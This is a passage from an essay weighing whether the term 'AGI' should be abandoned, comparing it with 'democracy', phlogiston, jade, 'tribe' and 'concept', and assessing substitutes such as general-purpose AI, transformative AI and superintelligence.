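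- The word picks out something other than what its users want to talk about, or nothing at all.
- People get into verbal disputes because they use it differently.
- Using it has bad effects.
- People can easily say what they want to say in better terms.

Cappelen is arguing against using the word "democracy", not against elections. He thinks people can have every argument they care about without the word. In a quarrel over a voting bill in Texas, they can ask whether the state should restrict postal voting or shorten polling hours. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, grades countries on 60 features and combines the grades into one score for democracy. Cappelen would be happy to discuss the 60 features and leave out the total. Someone who treated AGI this way would report a system's ten marks on the scale devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, without adding them up.

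### Do people share a meaning?

Cappelen's boldest claim is that "democracy" most likely has no meaning. People can use a meaningless word with complete confidence. He cites François Recanati's argument that the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan introduced some terms without giving them a proper meaning, and that Lacan's students, who used them to mean whatever he meant, weren't saying anything either.

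Something similar could happen with "AGI". Toner's favourite definition, which she credits to Joe Carlsmith, ends with "the thing everyone else is talking about". It's a joke, but many people probably do use the word this way, trusting that somebody else knows what it means, and if everybody did, there would be nothing for anyone to be right or wrong about.

But some people have worked out what they mean by "AGI". A journalist who relies on others for the word's meaning will get OpenAI's definition if she asks OpenAI and Chollet's if she asks ARC Prize. The word is therefore ambiguous rather than meaningless, and its meanings agree on clear cases, such as that a spam filter is not AGI.

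So people do share some meaning of "AGI", but not one that would settle whether a system like Astra is AGI. Toner needs only this weaker premise, because she objects to people using the word about systems that meet some definitions and fail others. However, the weaker premise also weakens the argument, because people can share enough of a meaning to name a research field without sharing enough to classify a particular machine.

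### Phlogiston, jade and tribes

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that things gave off a substance called phlogiston when they burned. This explained why a large log leaves only a little ash, but not why metals get heavier when they are heated in air. Antoine Lavoisier explained the extra weight by showing that the metal combines with oxygen, and within a few decades hardly any chemist used the concept of phlogiston.

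Vallor thinks general intelligence is the same sort of mistake. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog post, quotes her view that the concept "does not refer to anything real" and that scientists have better ways to explain whatever it was used to explain. They now break intelligence down into many capabilities that a creature or machine can have in different combinations. King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* reports a related reason that Alison Gopnik gave at a meeting to mark 75 years of the Turing test. She said that there are only trade-offs between kinds of intelligence, and that today's AI is good at one kind, achieving a set goal.

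Trade-offs don't rule out a machine that is good enough at everything. A family car is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, but most households can do all their driving in one. Vallor's comparison with phlogiston is more convincing if "general intelligence" means a single ingredient that makes people good at many things. If Godfrey Thomson was right that each mental test draws on many small processes, there is no such ingredient.

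But most definitions of AGI don't mention an ingredient. OpenAI's charter, for example, describes work that a system can do. Someone can want a faster car without believing in a substance called speed. The blogger makes a similar reply. He agrees with Vallor that general intelligence makes little sense as a scientific goal, partly because no rule of thumb works well for every problem. But he compares AGI as a product to the word processor. In the 1960s, offices employed many people to type documents. Word processors didn't do all of that work, but they did enough to change the job completely. He thinks AGI would similarly be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

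A term can have a clear meaning before anything fits it. "The first person on Mars" doesn't pick anyone out today, but we know what it would take for someone to fit the description. Likewise, if no machine is yet AGI by Hassabis's definition, that shows only that nobody has built one.

"Jade" is a different case, because it turned out to name two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Mineralogists use the narrower names, but jewellers still sell both as jade, and a customer about to spend a lot of money asks which one it is. Discovering that a word names two things isn't by itself a reason to drop it, but people do need narrower words, and need to ask for them when the difference matters.

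A third possibility is that the word names a loose cluster of features, which works as long as the features usually occur together. Cappelen discusses the anthropologist Aidan Southall, who argued in 1970 that "tribe" fails this test. People thought of a tribe as a self-sufficient, politically independent society with its own language, culture and religion. Southall pointed out that sovereign states now claim all inhabited land, so no such society is politically independent, and he argued that the other features don't go together. He concluded that anthropologists should drop the word.

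On present evidence, AGI is somewhere between jade and a loose cluster. Its definitions describe different things, just as "jadeite" and "nephrite" name different minerals, so it makes sense to ask an executive which kind of AGI he means. But a piece of jade is either jadeite or nephrite, whereas a single system could satisfy several definitions of AGI. Models that are good at one kind of task also tend to be good at others. Whether AGI turns out to be more like "tribe" depends on whether machines' abilities still occur together when nobody trains each one separately.

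Chen and colleagues, quoted in Daily Nous, object that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for current models. That is true, but people's abilities usually go together and we can't yet assume the same of a machine's, so it is reasonable to ask for more evidence about machines.

So of the three, phlogiston would give the most direct reason to drop the word "AGI", and AGI resembles it least.

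### What the false agreement costs

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse. The trap that matters most to the case for dropping the word is the "illusion of consensus". Because the term sounds familiar, people assume they agree on what the field is trying to do and don't discuss what it should be trying to do. The researchers still think open disagreement about a concept can be useful, as with privacy and fairness, which also have rival meanings.

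They claim that the vast majority of references to AGI fall into this trap, but they support this with examples rather than a count. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which they cite for a different purpose, is an example of how this can happen. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's public charter in 2024 would not have known about the reported $100 billion profit test, and so would have been wrong about what the company had to achieve before Microsoft lost its rights. The mistake probably did outsiders little harm, because OpenAI never invoked the clause.

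Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry about a general version of this problem, which they call conceptual arbitrage. Developers decide what a goal means in practice, and they can benefit if everyone else understands it differently. For instance, a hospital manager who hears that a company has built AGI may assume that the system can run a ward overnight, when the company has only shown that the system can pass medical exams.

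The illusion may have weakened since they wrote, because anyone who followed the news in September 2026 knows that people disagree about AGI. But people can know that a word has two meanings and still mix them up, as Carnap admitted he had with "confirm". Cappelen thinks the case for dropping a term is very strong when writers define it in many ways and keep forgetting that they do, and when there are already millions of uses that nobody can correct. Most of that is true of "AGI". Someone who reads a 2015 forecast in 2035 may well assume that its author meant the same thing by "AGI" as she does.

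It is therefore plausible that the word does harm, but nobody has measured how much, so it is hard to say how large a benefit would outweigh it.

### Opposing the goal and opposing the word

Most of the other traps concern AGI as a goal. The clearest example is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off decisions about what it is for. An engineer knows what load to test a bridge with, but a company that builds a system for every possible use can't say what normal use is, so it is hard to test whether the system works. Calling the system "powerful AI" instead would not solve this problem.

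Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the view that AGI is a good goal and that researchers only need to define it better. They concede that the DeepMind researchers of 2023 avoided the illusion of consensus by setting out how other definitions differ, and they don't rule out that somebody could avoid all six traps. They still reject this view, for three reasons:

- People often want AGI as a goal because it would give the whole field a single vision. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think researchers should pursue many specific goals, and should involve more of the people whom AI affects in choosing them.
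- The words "intelligence" and "general" have such strong associations that people will project utopias and disasters onto AGI, however carefully anyone defines it.
- Grand stories about one goal make it easy to forget people's needs. If the field must have an overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

The preference for many goals would be a reason against pursuing AGI even if everyone meant the same thing by it, so it isn't an argument about the word. The point about associations is mostly about the word, and a new name might help. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' proposal to benefit human beings is open to their own objection, because nearly everyone wants technology to benefit people but they disagree about what that means. OpenAI's mission already says that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do suggest settling such disagreements by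 letting the public take part in the decisions and hold the developers to account.

People can therefore oppose the goal without opposing the word, or vice versa. Amodei dropped the word "AGI" and went on trying to build something very similar. A campaigner who wants governments to ban AGI opposes the goal but needs a name for what they should ban. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term throughout their paper and deliberately don't define it.

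### Four substitutes

Toner thinks people use "AGI" mainly to predict that everything will change after a certain point and to say that AI still has a long way to go. They also use it to distinguish versatile systems from narrow ones and to say how much is at stake. A different term could serve each of these purposes.

| Substitute | Usual meaning | Job it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Specific milestones | Named events, such as AI doing all AI research | Predicting a sudden change and its cause |
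| General-purpose AI | AI that can do a wide variety of tasks | Distinguishing versatile systems from narrow ones |
| Transformative AI | AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Saying how much is at stake |
| Superintelligence | AI far better than people at nearly everything | Saying how far AI could still go |

Someone who gives up "AGI" has plenty of other terms to choose from, but could easily pick one with the same problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, found 101 definitions for 69 terms.

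**Specific milestones.** Toner suggests four events that might set off a drastic change: AI that fully automates AI research, AI as adaptable as humans, AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration. These are much more informative than "AGI", because each comes with a reason to expect a change. For example, automated research could lead to very rapid progress, and adaptable machines could cause permanent job losses.

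They aren't equally clear, though. AI "as adaptable as humans" is close to Chollet's definition of AGI, so people who disagree about how to measure Astra's learning will disagree about this too. Consciousness has no agreed test, and philosophers argue about it at least as much as about intelligence. Self-sufficiency is the clearest of the four, since we can ask who would mine the copper and repair the power lines if people stopped. Full automation of research is a clear end point, but companies will probably announce partial versions, and people will then argue about whether a manager who approves the budget counts as taking part in the research.

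Toner also recommends that people who expect radical change name vivid milestones, because phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" bore readers and mean different things to different people. One of her examples is humanity's energy output growing tenfold every year, which nobody would miss. People now use energy at a rate of roughly 20 trillion watts, so after four such years they would be using more than the Earth receives from the Sun. But a milestone this extreme comes much too late to serve as a warning to a translator about her job, and milestones early enough to be useful tend to be harder to define.

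**General-purpose AI.** The European Union's AI Act applies this term to models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts published in January 2025, uses it for its whole subject. The report says that several existing systems already qualify, and keeps "AGI" for a possible future system that matches or beats people at almost all cognitive tasks. Toner jokes that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is "obviously a totally different thing" from artificial general intelligence, but the term does leave out the comparison with humans, which causes most of the trouble.

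"Significant generality" is as vague as anything in the definitions of AGI, but the European Commission gave a rule of thumb for it in guidelines issued in July 2025. A model normally counts if its developers used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A weather model trained with that much computing wouldn't count, because it does only one thing. Unlike people who argue about AGI, companies know whose interpretation they have to deal with, even if they disagree with it.

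But a fixed number can go out of date. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of American export controls in the 1990s, which set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million operations a second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade. The definition of "general-purpose AI" will probably need similar updates, but it isn't becoming unclear in the way that "AGI" did. The term also does the least to replace "AGI" in headlines, because general-purpose AI has been on sale for years and its arrival is no longer news.

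In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was deciding what to fund, and for that purpose a system's effects matter more than whether it resembles a mind. The term also covers systems that change society this much while remaining worse than humans at most tasks.

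However, "transformative AI" is useless for deciding whether a new model qualifies on the day of its release, because the model's effects depend on how many people adopt it and what governments allow, and may take decades to appear. Ajeya Cotra defined the term more exactly in 2020 as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. But Toner reports that some of the people who have thought most about this now expect huge changes that might not show up in economic figures. By 2022 Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone had proposed three levels of transformative AI, because people were using the word for changes of very different sizes. "Transformative" is also a common word in advertising, so companies can use it without meaning what Karnofsky meant.

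Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines its title term as an intellect that greatly exceeds people's cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Toner recommends the word for saying that AI could still improve enormously. She admits that it's as fuzzy as "AGI", but thinks the fuzziness doesn't matter yet because today's systems are still far from superintelligence, as AI once was from AGI. One of her readers replied that misleading definitions of superintelligence were already starting to appear.

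The reader was right, probably sooner than Toner expected. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone "personal superintelligence", by which he meant something closer to a very good assistant. By the end of 2026, federal agencies had to apply the term to spam filters, and Musk had declared that superintelligence had arrived. Toner could fairly answer that superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is still a long way from any existing system. But she was recommending the word, and its meaning had become unclear anyway. "AGI" became harder to use as machines began to meet some of its definitions, but politicians and company leaders had reasons to claim "superintelligence" early, and they made the term unclear while machines were still far from it.

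So the premise that there is a better term for each use of "AGI" is true only for some uses. Researchers and regulators can say "general-purpose AI" when they mean versatile systems, and forecasters can name a milestone. For describing how far AI could still go, Toner's plainer phrase, "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", is now safer than "superintelligence". But none of these substitutes refers to the research community that adopted "AGI" in 2002, or to everything people have argued about under that name.

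### Is the rest worth keeping?

Edouard Machery, who thinks scientists should stop trying to define life, has also argued that psychologists should stop using the word "concept". In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2010) explains that our knowledge of dogs comes in at least three forms, which are an idea of a typical dog (a prototype), memories of particular dogs (exemplars), and a rough theory of why dogs are as they are. He thinks these have little in common and that we often use them in separate mental processes. He concludes that psychologists who look for facts about concepts in general are wasting their time, and should talk about prototypes, exemplars and theories instead.

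Machery avoids the question of whether concepts exist, because the answer depends on disputes about how words refer to things. He instead proposes a practical test for scientific terms. If a term doesn't pick out a natural kind (a group that supports many scientific generalisations), scientists should drop it unless keeping it clearly does more good than harm.

This test favours elimination whenever the harms and benefits are close. "AGI" makes communication simpler and connects new work to two decades of older work, but it also leads people to argue about whether machines have passed a threshold that nobody has defined. Nobody has measured either effect, so someone who accepts Machery's presumption will drop the word, while someone who thinks we should leave words alone until they are shown to do harm will keep it, even if the two agree on all the evidence. The presumption is reasonable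 for a word that scientists use to classify things, but "AGI" also appears in places such as conference titles, where it doesn't need to pick out a natural kind.

Machery also has a useful reply to the complaint that doing without the word "concept" would be awkward. When psychologists need a general term, he says, they can talk about "bodies of knowledge used in higher cognition". The phrase is clumsy, but it won't lead anyone to look for something these bodies of knowledge all share. Similarly, if people said "AI systems that can do many of the things people do" instead of "AGI", few would ask on what date such systems arrived.

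Other scholars mostly resisted Machery's conclusion. Weiskopf (2020) argues in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts* that the evidence supports recognising several kinds of concept, not abandoning the general notion, much as Brigandt argued about species. Justin Couchman and colleagues argued in a commentary printed with Machery's article that the different ways of sorting things all serve to let us treat similar things similarly, and that dropping the word would make it harder to study what those ways share. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Doing Without Concepts*, the book on which the article is based, concluded that Machery's case fell far short of his "drastic" conclusion. Psychologists still use the word "concept". Cappelen is sympathetic to Machery's view but also uses the word, even in the title of his own book, explaining that avoiding it would have made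 the book harder to read.

Defenders of "AGI" can also object that an unclear word helps people find allies. Cappelen considers this objection for "democracy", a word people might use to recognise their own side, as football supporters use team shirts. He answers that "coordination requires shared thoughts and plans, not similar T-shirts". This is too strong as a general rule. Annie Alexander and her trappers built a museum together without agreeing on what it was for, though they did need exact rules for preserving the specimens.

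Another objection is that the same argument would make us give up "justice" and "love". Cappelen replies that a word has to be badly defective and easy to improve on before we should abandon it, and that he doesn't know whether those words are. By this standard, "AGI" is easier to give up than "democracy", because hardly anyone outside a small community used "AGI" before 2022 and no constitution depends on it.

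Cappelen's critics disagree about where his argument works. The philosopher Tristram McPherson told him that it was compelling for theorists but naive about practical politics, where people use words to win. *Keep using "democracy" in political theory* (2025), however, disputes his case for theorists in particular. Cappelen accepts that people can give up a word in some settings and keep it in others, citing those who talk about "karmic energies" only at yoga. But he doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between theory and practice. That line is also hard to draw for AGI, since a remark to reporters at a product launch can affect share prices and forecasts within hours.

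If careful researchers stop saying "AGI" and companies don't, the harm from the word could increase. Readers will see it just as often, but mostly from people with something to sell, and fewer researchers will be there to ask what it means. The argument for elimination assumes that the harm ends when people stop using the word, which is true if everyone stops. Cappelen admits that getting everyone to stop would be very hard, though anthropologists have nearly given up "primitive" and psychologists have given up "mental retardation". Those words insulted people, which is a stronger reason to stop than confusion.

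Researchers can reduce this problem by following the rest of Wilde's example. He refused the barrister's word, but he also told the court what he thought of the story. When a reporter asks whether Astra is AGI, a researcher could say that she doesn't use the term, and then explain which jobs she would trust Astra to do overnight without supervision.
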